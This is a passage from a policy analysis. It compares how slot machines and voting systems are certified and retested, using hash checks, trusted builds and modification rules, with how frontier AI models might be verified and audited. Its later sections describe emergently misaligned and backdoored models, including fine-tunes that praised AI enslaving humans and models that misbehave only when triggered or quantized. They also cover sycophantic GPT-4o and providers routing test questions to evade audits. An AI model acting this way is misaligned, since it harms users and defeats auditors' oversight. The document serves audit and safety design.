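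A hash also can't show which model the public is using unless someone can check it against the live weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a trust to manage public training data, suggests that if a developer rents computers from a cloud company, that company could do the check. If the developer uses its own computers, the trust would need access to the weights, perhaps in encrypted form. Without that access, the trust could do little, by the paper's own account.

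Harmless changes to model files can also cause hash mismatches. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a project on modelling physical systems, removed identifying information from its model files, which changed their hashes but not the weights. It then had to publish a list linking the old hashes to the new ones. A frontier developer that reformatted its weights for new chips would need a similar record, or an innocent mismatch would look like a substitution.

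*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method between a hash and a full deposit. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer can then run a test that an auditor requests and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced the result. The proof keeps the weights secret, but the method doesn't hide the model's architecture, which frontier developers often want to keep secret too.

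For now, the most practical option is probably a hash combined with a legal duty to keep the matching weights, instructions, filters and serving code for several years. A government could collect the hashes in a register like the one that *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes. The penalty for failing to produce the files would have to exceed the damages a developer might face if a court examined them. Otherwise, the developer could save money by losing the files.

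## Checking that the running version is the tested version

A laboratory can read every line of a slot game's code and confirm that three cherries pay ten credits, but this doesn't help a player whose machine runs a version that pays nine. The review applies to a machine only if three conditions are met. The compiled program must come from the source code that the laboratory read. The manufacturer must ship exact copies of that program. The machine in the casino or polling place must still be running its copy unaltered.

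### From source code to compiled program

To check that a program matches its source code, Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) normally compiles the manufacturer's source code separately and compares the hashes of the result with those of the compiled files the manufacturer sent. If they match, the supplied code produced the supplied program. GLI can instead conduct a witnessed build, in which its staff watch the manufacturer compile the program and take the hashes. This gives less assurance, because the manufacturer controls the computer and an observer can't see everything it does.

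Many compilers write the current time into the program, so two builds of the same code made a minute apart differ by a few characters. Their hashes then look completely different and don't show whether the files differ in a time stamp or in a payout rule. GLI makes the manufacturer responsible for providing a way around this problem. The usual solutions are to compile with a fixed date or to blank out the time stamp in both files before hashing them. Blanking needs care, because the comparison will also miss any other differences in the blanked part.

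Trusting a match also requires trusting the compiler, and GLI often uses one the manufacturer supplied. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a doctored compiler could insert a back door into a program whose source code looked clean. If the manufacturer and the laboratory both used such a compiler, both builds would contain the back door and their hashes would still match. Getting the compiler directly from its publisher removes most of this risk.

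The EAC makes the laboratory's build the official one, which avoids the comparison. After reviewing the source code, the laboratory records a hash of every part of it. It then wipes a computer, installs the compiler and other tools, and records a hash of that set-up. The manufacturer may watch. Before compiling, the laboratory checks that neither the code nor the set-up has changed. It then hashes the compiled program and the installation disks. It installs the program on the test machines before testing ends and hashes every file on each machine.

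This is the trusted build. The EAC allows no later "final" build, so a manufacturer can't quietly add a last correction. If the manufacturer later modifies the system, the laboratory can retrieve the old set-up from storage, check its hash and compile the changed files there.

### From build to certified copy

Copying a file exactly is easy, so the main risk is that the wrong party supplies the copy or the hash. In Texas, the test laboratory generates the trusted hashes, the EAC passes them to the state, and the state gives them to counties, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation*. A county can therefore check the manufacturer's software without relying on the manufacturer for the hash. The EAC can also visit factories to confirm that the systems they ship match the certified one. Its manual calls for a visit at least every two years, with at least 24 hours'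 notice.

A hash check can miss an untested version if the reference hashes come from the wrong copy of the software. Mechler (2020), in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, reviewed a system for Texas and found this problem in the instructions for the computer that manages elections. ES&S, the manufacturer, told users to record "golden" hashes immediately after installing the software and to compare later hashes with those. This would reveal a change made after installation, but if someone had installed the wrong version, every later check would still pass.

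### Checking machines in the field

Manufacturers must give election officials tools for checking voting machines. For hardware, these may be detailed photographs of the circuit boards. For software on an ordinary computer, the tool is typically a disk or memory stick that starts the computer independently and hashes its files. Some devices can't start that way, so the manufacturer has to provide another procedure.

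The EAC's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026) describes such a check, done over two days in September 2025. County staff copied the software from each scanner onto a USB drive and computed the hashes on a separate laptop. ES&S had trained them and stayed to advise, but did not touch the machines. The staff checked the election management computer, four high-speed scanners, all 23 polling place scanners and a random sample of seven ballot-marking devices, and every hash matched.

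Checking all the polling place scanners eliminates sampling error, but checking seven ballot-marking devices provides weaker evidence. If a tenth of a large stock of devices had the wrong software, a random sample of seven would include at least one affected device only about 52 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁷).

The EAC can review machines in the field only with the permission of state or local authorities, and Cochise County had volunteered. EAC (2025) reports that earlier visits to Hawaii and to Douglas County, Nebraska, produced no findings either. The agency visited two more counties in the summer of 2025, according to its *Benton County, Washington Hash Verification Project* (2026) and *Scott County, Iowa Hash Verification Project* (2025). These clean results are reassuring about those places, but officials who suspected they had caused a problem would be less likely to invite a federal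 inspector.

Such checks seem to be uncommon. The EAC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 48 requests for hash values in the fiscal year, from nine states, two townships and 30 of the more than 3,000 US counties. The *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 54 requests. The true number of checks is probably higher, since counties can get hashes from their state, but Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* (2021) says that most jurisdictions don't check hashes before and after each election. The EAC advised Cochise County to check hashes regularly.

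Checks have occasionally found the wrong software. In 2003 California caught Diebold installing uncertified software in four counties, according to Zero Day. More often, they find no problem. After the 2020 election, Pro V&V extracted software from a random sample of machines in six Georgia counties and found no sign of tampering, according to The Columbian.

### A check that could not fail

In August 2020, while following ES&S's checking procedure, Mechler forgot to load the file of trusted hashes. The program still reported that the scanner's software matched.

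ES&S's script used a common program called diff, which lists the differences between two files. When given only one file, diff listed no differences and issued a separate error message. The script ignored the error and treated the empty list as a match. Mechler found the same mistake in the scripts for the company's other scanners and voting devices. The script could have avoided this mistake by checking the number that diff returns when it finishes, which is 0 for identical files, 1 for different files and 2 for trouble.

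An ordinary test of the tool could easily miss this, because a script given a good copy and then an altered one would get the right answer both times. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had advised the EAC in 2008 to develop a way to test these tools, and four years later reported that the EAC had no plans to do so, according to Zero Day. The EAC's current manual does require laboratories to test that the tools work properly. Election officials can also run the tool once with the trusted file missing and once with an altered file, to check that it reports a failure each time.

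Texas had a second problem with the ExpressVote, a ballot-marking device whose hashes sometimes really didn't match. ES&S blamed a small image file that showed a copyright date when the device started. Some updates left the old image in place, and the company told counties to treat the resulting mismatch as a match. State officials objected that counties had only ES&S's assurance that the mismatch was harmless. Pro V&V examined the update process to confirm that it installed the same executable files as the trusted build and added no other software. Weeks before the presidential election, the laboratories, the EAC and Texas agreed that counties could use the devices.

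That was probably right about the image, but an attacker would then know which file officials had learned to ignore. It would be safer to list the hashes of both the old and new images as acceptable, so that any other version would still cause an alarm.

Who does the checking also matters. Mechler wrote that ES&S staff had verified hashes on behalf of customers, which he called a conflict of interest at best. ES&S told Zero Day that its technicians did not do this, but its contract with Collin County, Texas, made the warranty void unless the company did the acceptance testing of its own equipment. Small counties may have little choice but to rely on the vendor. Douglas Jones, who once chaired Iowa's board of voting machine examiners, wrote in a comment on Appel and Greenhalgh's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* that most counties lack the expertise and could share an office that had it. Watson,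 a second Texas examiner, wanted the checking program to need less human input. Both examiners still recommended certifying the system.

### Asking a machine about itself

Casino inspectors can check many slot machines without opening them. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Slot machine control programs and operating systems* requires that an outside device be able to validate a game's critical content, usually through a standard connection called a Game Authentication Terminal. The inspector's computer requests a hash, which the slot machine calculates and returns. Machines must also authenticate their own programs and, if one fails, report the error to the casino's monitoring system and stop accepting play.

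Private firms also do much of this work. GLI's *Customized Casino Solutions (CCS)* advertises audits that identify the critical software on each machine and check whether its approval is still valid. The second check matters because a machine can have an exact copy of a version whose approval the regulator has since revoked. Outdated software may be a more common problem than tampering. *California inspects slots at tribal casinos* (2008) reports that state inspectors said 40 percent of the machines they examined at tribal casinos ran obsolete software. Tribal representatives disputed the analysis, and one lawyer said the software did not affect the machines' integrity. Figures on how often regulators make routine checks are hard to find.

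When a machine reports the hash of its own software, altered software can give the expected answer. Appel and Greenhalgh argue that this is why election security experts never relied much on hash checks. An inspector can rule out a stored answer by sending a random number that the machine must include in its calculation, but a cheating program could keep a clean copy of the approved file and hash that instead. VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation* describes machines that compute a hash of their software and display it as a QR code, so they too need some protection beneath the software being checked.

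Removing the storage and reading it on a separate computer is safer, provided no one has tampered with that computer, as Ron Harris did with inspection laptops in Nevada.

In elections where voters mark paper ballots, officials can also detect a wrong result by recounting a random sample by hand, without knowing anything about the software. Appel and Greenhalgh recommend doing this after every election.

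### Rebuilding an AI model

Retraining a frontier model, the counterpart of recompiling a program, would be unlikely to reproduce its weights exactly, even with an unlimited budget. One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and the tiny differences grow over months of training.

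Researchers have tried checking only parts of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues had the developer save the weights at regular intervals and record which data it used in between. An auditor repeats a few of the intervals and accepts small differences in the results. Later researchers found ways to fake records that passed, partly by exploiting that tolerance. Sampling can also miss falsified intervals. If a developer falsified 10 of 1,000 intervals, an auditor who repeated 20 at random would catch the falsification only about 18 percent of the time.

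*Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) removes the tolerance by fixing the order of the additions so that different types of chip give exactly the same result. Two companies do the same training, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagreed and repeats only that step. The method gives the right answer if at least one of the two companies is honest. But somebody has to pay for the training twice, and a frontier developer would have to give its data and code to another company.

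AI evaluators need this link less than slot machine laboratories do. A laboratory draws its conclusions from reading the source code, so it has to connect that code to the program. Evaluators mostly test the trained model itself, so their findings about its behaviour don't depend on knowing how the developer made it. Proof of training would matter for claims about the training, such as a claim that the developer left out data on dangerous viruses or stayed below an agreed limit on computing power.

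### What reaches the user

A hash identifies a file of weights exactly, so it should be easy to show whether the released weights are the ones that were tested, but companies don't always do this. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote on the answers of anonymous models. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower. If LMArena had published a hash of the weights it tested, anyone who downloaded the model could have seen that its weights were different.

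Even identical weights can behave differently in use, because the user meets a whole system:

| Part of the system | What it does | How a change could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the computer keeps for each weight | Cutting 16 bits to 4 saves about three-quarters of the memory but alters some answers |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions that users usually don't see | The model may discuss subjects it avoided during testing |
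| Filters | Block certain requests and answers | A dangerous answer may get through |
| Tools | Let the model search, run programs or send messages | A harmless error in text may become a harmful action |
| Routing | Chooses which model answers each request | Some users may get a model that nobody tested |

Some of these changes have already caused trouble. In May 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the change. That August, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Anthropic reported that the fault affected 16 percent of the model's requests in the worst hour and that the company's usual evaluations did not detect it.

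An AI certificate would therefore need to list all five parts along with the hash of the weights. An auditor would also need some way to check that the live service matched the list.

### Recognising a model by its answers

One way to check the running version is to compare its answers with those of a model known to be genuine. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collected an average of ten answers per prompt and tested whether the two groups of answers differed by more than chance. The test had a median detection rate of 77 percent against a range of alterations, such as reduced precision and extra training. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. Customers of these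 services were not getting quite the model named, though the providers may have had innocent reasons, such as saving memory.

A provider can make cheating much harder to detect by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, or by recognising test questions and sending those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) considered both tactics and found that methods using only the text of the answers had serious limits. If a provider substitutes the cheaper model for a tenth of requests, the average difference from the genuine model's answers shrinks to a tenth, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. The probabilities the model assigned to each word give a stronger test, but many providers don't reveal them.

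An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can do better by rerunning requests and comparing the answers, which is the closest AI equivalent to recounting ballots. But the answers often differ even when the model is the same. When Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent the same request to a model 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off, he got 80 different answers, because the model's arithmetic varied with how busy the server was. After he changed the arithmetic to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version of his method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without it.

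*DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that tolerates the variation. A model normally chooses each word partly at random. If the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random numbers the provider used, the copy should choose almost all the same words, so frequent disagreement is suspicious. Given 300 tokens of output (about 200 words) from an honest run and 300 from a run reduced to 4-bit precision, the test would rate the reduced run as more suspicious over 99.9 percent of the time.

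For a secret model, the auditor would have to run the trusted copy on the developer's premises or under similar protection. The auditor would also need to wait until the service had answered the requests before choosing which ones to rerun. Otherwise the developer could use the tested model only for the requests it expected the auditor to check.

### Having the chip vouch for the software

Hardware attestation addresses the problem that altered software can misreport what it is. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key that ordinary software can't read. As the computer starts, the protected hardware hashes the software it loads, then uses the key to sign a statement containing that hash and a fresh number from whoever requested the statement. The same method can cover the model's weights and system prompt. Nvidia sells AI chips that support attestation, and Apple has used it since 2024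 for some of its AI features. Before sending a request for one of those features, an iPhone checks the server's attestation, and it refuses to send the request if the server's software isn't on a public list.

Attestation depends on the key remaining secret, even from the people who own the computer. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory. They extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, and could make AI software appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when it was not. Chip companies generally don't promise to stop attackers who can physically handle the machine. An AI developer or its cloud provider has that access, so an auditor who relied on attestation would also need tamper-evident seals, cameras or surprise visits to the data centre.

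## When an update requires a new test

A hash check can show that a program has changed, but not whether the change matters. Manufacturers would have a good reason to leave faults unfixed if every change ended the certificate. But if they could decide for themselves which changes mattered, the certified version might soon be one that nobody uses.

A regulator can list the parts that matter and require a new test whenever one of them changes. This rule is easy to apply, but it requires tests for harmless edits to listed parts and misses harmful edits to other parts. A regulator can instead decide based on the possible effect of the change. That is closer to what the public cares about, but someone has to predict the effect before testing and may get it wrong. Nevada relies mostly on a list of parts, and the EAC mostly on possible effects.

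### Any change to the control program

The Nevada Gaming Commission defines a modification as a change to an approved gaming device that "affects the manner or mode of play of the device", and the definition expressly includes "a change to control programs". The control program includes error handling, so a manufacturer that corrects one line in the code for an error message has modified the machine, even if no player could notice the change.

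Changing artwork or sound that players don't need in order to understand the game does not count as a modification. A manufacturer could write new music without a new approval, but probably could not redraw the cherries to look like jackpot symbols. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect the result of each bet, but it doesn't account for the possibility that louder celebrations of small wins would keep people playing longer.

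Replacing one component with another that the state has already approved is not a modification either, so a manufacturer can get alternatives approved in advance and switch between them later.

GLI is stricter about testing. It requires re-testing, examination and re-certification for all modifications. For a software change, the manufacturer must describe the change, list the affected modules and supply new source code for the entire program, because GLI can't verify the finished program from only part of the code. The manufacturer doesn't have to resubmit documents that are still correct, such as the earlier calculation if the payouts and the mathematics are the same. It can refer to those instead.

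An RNG can need recertification even if its code hasn't changed, when a manufacturer moves it to a different microprocessor or uses it to draw from a range of numbers that GLI hasn't tested. Suppose an RNG produces a raw number from 0 to 255. A game with 64 outcomes can assign four raw numbers to each. But 256 numbers can't be divided evenly among 80 outcomes, so a careless programmer might assign four to 16 of the outcomes and three to the other 64. Those 16 outcomes would then come up a third more often than the others, even though the RNG was working as before.

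### The possible effect of a change

Under the EAC's certification manual, a change to a voting system is minor only if it does not alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation. A change can't be minor if it has "reasonable and identifiable potential" to affect the system's performance and compliance with the standard. The EAC approves minor changes, which older documents call de minimis changes, through an engineering change order. Other changes to existing hardware or software are modifications, which need testing and a new certificate.

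The manufacturer explains why it considers a change minor. The laboratory then either endorses the change in writing or reclassifies it as a modification. The EAC makes the final decision. A manufacturer that puts an unapproved change into use risks losing the system's certificate and its right to apply for others.

These rules come from version 3.0 of the certification manual, which still appears to be in force. The EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 9 March but governs laboratories. The commissioners' vote to approve it, recorded in the EAC's *Tally Vote Package Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), did not cover the certification manual. The draft *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* keeps the same definitions, so adopting it would change little here.

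Until 2019 the EAC used the de minimis category mainly for hardware, and treated a change as a modification if a laboratory had to test it. The EAC's *NOC 19-01* (2019), one of the notices in which the agency clarifies its rules, extended the category to software. The EAC wanted manufacturers to respond faster to security threats and to new local requirements. A minor software change should have six characteristics:

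- It updates a separate component without affecting how the whole system functions.
- It leaves the logic for counting and adding up votes alone, although it may reformat reports.
- It does not affect accuracy.
- It does no harm to performance, accessibility, usability, safety or security.
- It does not alter the overall configuration, for example by adding a new function to a voting machine.
- A laboratory can review or test it in less than about 100 hours.

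The rule about counting logic concerns a part of the system, and the 100-hour limit concerns effort. Most of the other rules concern a change's effects, which makes them circular. A laboratory must judge whether a change is harmless to decide how much to test it, but can't be sure the change does no harm to security until it has tested it. Allowing up to 100 hours of work before that judgement is a reasonable compromise.

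A modification needs three types of testing. Suppose a manufacturer changes how a scanner handles creased ballots. Delta testing covers the change itself, so the laboratory feeds the scanner creased ballots. Regression testing covers whatever else the change might have affected, such as the reading of flat ballots. Integration testing checks that the parts of the system still work together, from designing a ballot to reporting the totals.

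Before this testing begins, the laboratory has to confirm that the modified system is ready. The EAC's *NOC 15-01* (September 2015, according to the EAC's *Notices of Clarification*) requires the laboratory to review at least 1 percent of the changed code in every software package. If a manufacturer changes 5,000 lines in one package, the laboratory must review at least 50. This early review is meant to stop manufacturers from submitting unfinished work, and the full source code review comes later.

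The laboratory can also reuse earlier test results with the EAC's written permission. The component must be demonstrably identical to the one tested before, the requirements must be the same, and the test methods must be at least equivalent. Some new testing is still necessary because an unchanged component may not work properly with a changed one. The EAC encourages reuse, which can save a manufacturer from repeating tests such as a vibration test because of a software update.

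Sometimes a product needs a new test even though it hasn't changed. The EAC can send a certified system back for testing if newly discovered threats make the original tests inadequate.

### A power cord and a new version

Most of the change orders on the EAC's recent lists are mundane. In June 2026 the EAC approved a new power cord for ES&S's ExpressVote, which affected 17 certified versions of the company's voting system. It also let Hart replace a discontinued 8-gigabyte storage device with a 16-gigabyte one. Earlier that year it approved a carrying case with a solid wall in place of an opening, and corrections to a software list in the documents for Verity Vanguard 1.0. Documents need approval because officials rely on them to set up and check the machines.

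These approvals can be quick. MicroVote submitted a replacement laptop on 19 August 2026 and the EAC approved it the next day, according to *ECN-141* (2026), a repost of the agency's entry. The laboratory had presumably already done its analysis.

A modification takes much longer. Hart applied for certification of Verity Vanguard 1.1 on 7 August 2025. The EAC accepted the application on 20 November and certified the system on 26 June 2026, nearly 11 months after Hart applied. The dates don't show how much of that time was spent on testing. Figures on what manufacturers pay for modification testing are hard to find.

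### The patching problem

Microsoft normally releases security patches every month. If each one needed the seven months that Verity Vanguard 1.1 spent between acceptance and certification, a fully certified system would always be at least seven months out of date. Attackers can study a released patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a delay in installing it is particularly dangerous.

In 2019, the Associated Press found that the vast majority of 10,000 election jurisdictions used Windows 7 or an older operating system to create ballots, program voting machines or count votes. Microsoft was due to end free support for Windows 7 in January 2020. Some of the replacement systems counties were buying also ran on Windows 7.

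Certification was only one reason voting machines kept running old operating systems. Louisiana's secretary of state estimated that moving to Windows 10 would cost about $670 per machine, not including testing, configuration and deployment, according to Route Fifty's *Windows 7 machines prompt new election security worries* (2019). A county might have put that off even without certification rules. The rules gave manufacturers another reason to keep an old operating system, since changing it could mean months of testing.

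Microsoft offered federally certified voting systems free security updates for Windows 7 through the end of 2020, but someone still had to approve and install them. According to CyberScoop, the EAC said it could not decertify ES&S products just because another company had stopped supporting software inside them. The standard did not specify how long an operating system had to keep receiving patches after certification, so a system could remain certified while becoming easier to attack.

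Notice 19-01 followed in November 2019. It allowed a small patch, in principle, to be approved as a minor change, with less than about 100 hours of laboratory work. Moving to a new version of Windows would probably be too large a change to qualify.

The EAC's *VVSG Lifecycle Policy* (2023) covers changes to voting systems certified under a standard that the agency has since replaced. Manufacturers can still submit security updates, bug fixes, replacements for discontinued parts and changes that local law requires. They can also add or update a component if it meets the newest standard, even if the rest of the system doesn't. Other improvements don't qualify, so a manufacturer that wants to add features must eventually bring the whole system up to the newest standard. The EAC decides within five business days whether a change qualifies, but a qualifying change may still need testing.

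This division seems sensible because it keeps old systems safer without letting manufacturers develop them forever under old rules. It also makes old systems easier to keep. The EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of VVSG 2.0 Certified Voting Systems* (2026) reports that the agency had certified only two systems under VVSG 2.0 more than five years after adopting it. NPR's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment will take years and billions of dollars* (2026) reports that unless counties replace their equipment, its average age will be 9.3 years by the 2028 presidential election.

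In September 2025 the EAC (2025) announced a review of certified systems that were past their end-of-life dates. Greenhalgh (2025), an election security advocate, wrote that some certified systems still ran Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008. She wanted the EAC to deal with old software, but feared that sudden decertification would cause chaos before the 2026 elections. She also suspected political pressure, because a commissioner had linked the review to an order from President Trump.

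The resulting policy was much milder than she feared. Under the EAC's *NOC 26-01* (2026), a system loses its certificate only when the manufacturer no longer supports it and no jurisdiction uses it in federal elections. The agency describes this as record-keeping, not punishment. The policy avoids disrupting elections, but it doesn't help a county that still uses an unsupported system, because the system stays certified as long as any jurisdiction uses it in federal elections.

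### How often AI systems change

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day Hart applied for certification of Verity Vanguard 1.1. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, when Hart's update was still more than six months from certification. Anthropic released seven new Claude models in 2025.

A developer may also change a model without renaming it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in less than a year. System prompts, filters and tools can change between those updates.

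Time would be a bigger problem than money in retesting. By the January 2026 proposal's estimates, seven audits at the lowest AI Assurance Level would cost Anthropic between $2.1 million and $4.2 million a year, which is small for a leading developer. But at three weeks each, they would take 21 weeks, not counting any tests of new prompts, filters or tools.

### What triggers another assessment of an AI model

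The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer that signs it to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses and serious incidents. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

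This resembles the EAC's rule about potential effects, except that the developer makes the first judgement and no laboratory has to agree. California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. It requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial.

Some developers have used numerical triggers for retesting. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (which takes better algorithms into account) in areas relevant to the risks, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A later version, in February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every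 sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is closer to the EAC's approach. It covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes mean an earlier safety report no longer reasonably applies.

An outsider can check a number more easily than a judgement about risk. But a threshold for computing power is based on how much computation went into the model, and a small amount of computation can change a model's behaviour considerably.

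### Six changes under two rules

To apply Nevada's rule to AI, an auditor would first have to decide what corresponds to the control program. The table below includes everything that affects what an AI system answers or does. A fine-tune is further training on a fairly small set of examples, and a base model is the large model a developer builds its products from.

| Change | Under Nevada's rule | Under the EAC's rule |
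|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | A modification, even if one word changes | Minor if it only updates the date, but a modification if it changes what the model will discuss |
| Lower numerical precision | A modification | Probably a modification, because some answers will change |
| A looser filter | A modification | A modification, because it could reduce safety |
| A small fine-tune | A modification | A modification, because nobody can rule out wider effects |
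| Access to a new tool | A modification, because the code connecting the tool changes | Not minor, and possibly a new system, because it adds a component |
| A new base model | Effectively a new product | A new system that needs full testing |

Nevada's rule covers every change, including edits that don't matter. An auditor could narrow it by counting only the weights as the control program, but new prompts, filters and tools would then go untested. Under that definition, the unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 would not have counted as a modification.

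Slot machine manufacturers can avoid this dilemma by separating the code that decides a bet from the music that accompanies it. A chatbot's personality, unlike a slot machine's artwork, can affect the substance of what the chatbot tells people. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised bad ideas and validated users' doubts and anger. OpenAI had treated the update largely as an improvement in personality and helpfulness.

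The EAC's rule separates trivial edits from serious ones better, but five of the six changes still need more than a quick review, and the sixth, the new prompt, sometimes does too. How much to retest therefore matters more than whether to retest. Regression testing of a voting machine can focus on the parts a change could affect, because a programmer can trace which code uses the changed piece. Nobody can yet reliably trace the effects of a change to a model's weights in this way.

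### Small edits with large effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model ordinary questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported harmful or hostile answers in as many as 50 percent of cases.

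The effect depended on the user's request as well as the code. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model did not become hostile in this way. A reviewer who saw only the code in the two training sets would have had trouble predicting which would cause the problem.

An edit can also be tiny compared with the model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same kind of broad misbehaviour in a model with 14 billion weights by training a single small add-on to one layer. The add-on had roughly 19,000 adjustable numbers, about one for every 700,000 weights in the model, so its size would have been a very poor guide to its effect.

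Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can have odd effects too. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), also by Betley and colleagues, describes a model fine-tuned to use outdated bird names. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by citing the telegraph as a recent invention. A regression test limited to questions about birds would have missed this.

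Even a broad test can miss a change that appears only under certain conditions. In one of the insecure code experiments, the model misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues created models that behaved well at full precision but badly after an ordinary reduction in precision. Because they did this deliberately, their result reveals little about how often an honest developer would have the same problem, but it does show that an auditor shouldn't assume results at one precision apply at another.

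These experiments make it hard to justify a de minimis category based on how many weights changed or how much computing power the change took. A safer rule would be to run a broad set of automated tests after any change to the weights, and bring back human experts if the results moved by more than an agreed amount. The experiments don't show that most small fine-tunes are dangerous. Developers make many without any known disaster, and the worst results came from data chosen to study the problem.

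### Monitoring the live system

Automated monitoring can find problems that pre-release testing misses, partly because it covers far more conversations. Suppose a model fails once in a million conversations and has 100 million conversations a day. A test of 100,000 conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of including a failure, while the live service would produce about 100 failures a day. A monitor that detected a tenth of them would find about ten on the first day.

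By then, however, the failures have reached the public. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its automated evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. Finding the problem within days limited the damage from bad advice, but if a model gives someone working instructions for a chemical weapon, even one failure could be too many.

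Monitoring also detects only behaviour that someone knows to look for. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process at the time. The developer's own staff would usually run the monitor, so an outside auditor would need access to its results and a way to check that nobody had switched it off.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-based medical devices make some updates without a new application for each one, as long as the updates follow a predetermined change control plan that the agency approved along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, what results would be acceptable and what the risks are. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release.

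A frontier developer and its auditor could agree that the developer may revise the system prompt without approval if the revised system passes a fixed set of tests. A new tool, a looser filter or a new base model would still need the auditor's approval. The auditor could also test the system at the start under the least favourable permitted settings. If a model passed a test for dangerous biology advice with its filters switched off, for example, loosening them later would not require repeating that test.

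The plan would need limits on how long it lasted and how many changes it covered. Twenty revisions could each pass while moving the system slightly closer to the threshold, so the auditor should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally tested. Some of the tests should be secret and change over time, because a developer that runs the same tests after every update may end up training its model to pass them.

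Urgent repairs need a faster process. When a voting system can't be used in an imminent federal election without a modification, the EAC can grant a waiver that lets the manufacturer make the change first and have it tested afterwards. The waiver expires 60 days after the election, and the manufacturer may not describe the modified system as certified in the meantime. An AI developer could similarly block a newly discovered attack immediately and have an auditor examine the repair within a fixed period. If the repair caused new problems, the developer could return to the last certified version without waiting for a test, provided it had kept that version ready to run.

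## Who pays the laboratory and how independent it is

A retest protects the public only if the laboratory would report a bad result. In both gambling and elections, the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory.

A laboratory is independent of a manufacturer if it earns no more from passing a product than from failing one. It is independent of the regulator if it can report an unwelcome finding without losing work and the regulator could do its job without the laboratory. The regulator is independent of the government if politicians can't punish it for a technical decision they dislike. Few real arrangements fully meet any of these conditions.

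### The EAC's rules on conflicts of interest

The EAC forbids a laboratory from testing a voting system if the outcome would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the finances of the laboratory, its parent company or an employee who works on the test. An employee's financial interests include a spouse's shares and any job the employee is negotiating with the manufacturer. Testers may not accept gifts from manufacturers, although coffee and doughnuts generally don't count as gifts. Every year, laboratories must collect details of their testers' assets, debts, gifts and outside work.

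Taken literally, this rule would disqualify every laboratory, since one that fails a client's product may lose the client. The EAC avoids this by declaring that a contract for certification testing is not a conflict of interest, because it considers such testing the laboratory's duty and not an outside financial interest. The laboratory still has the same reason to keep its client happy.

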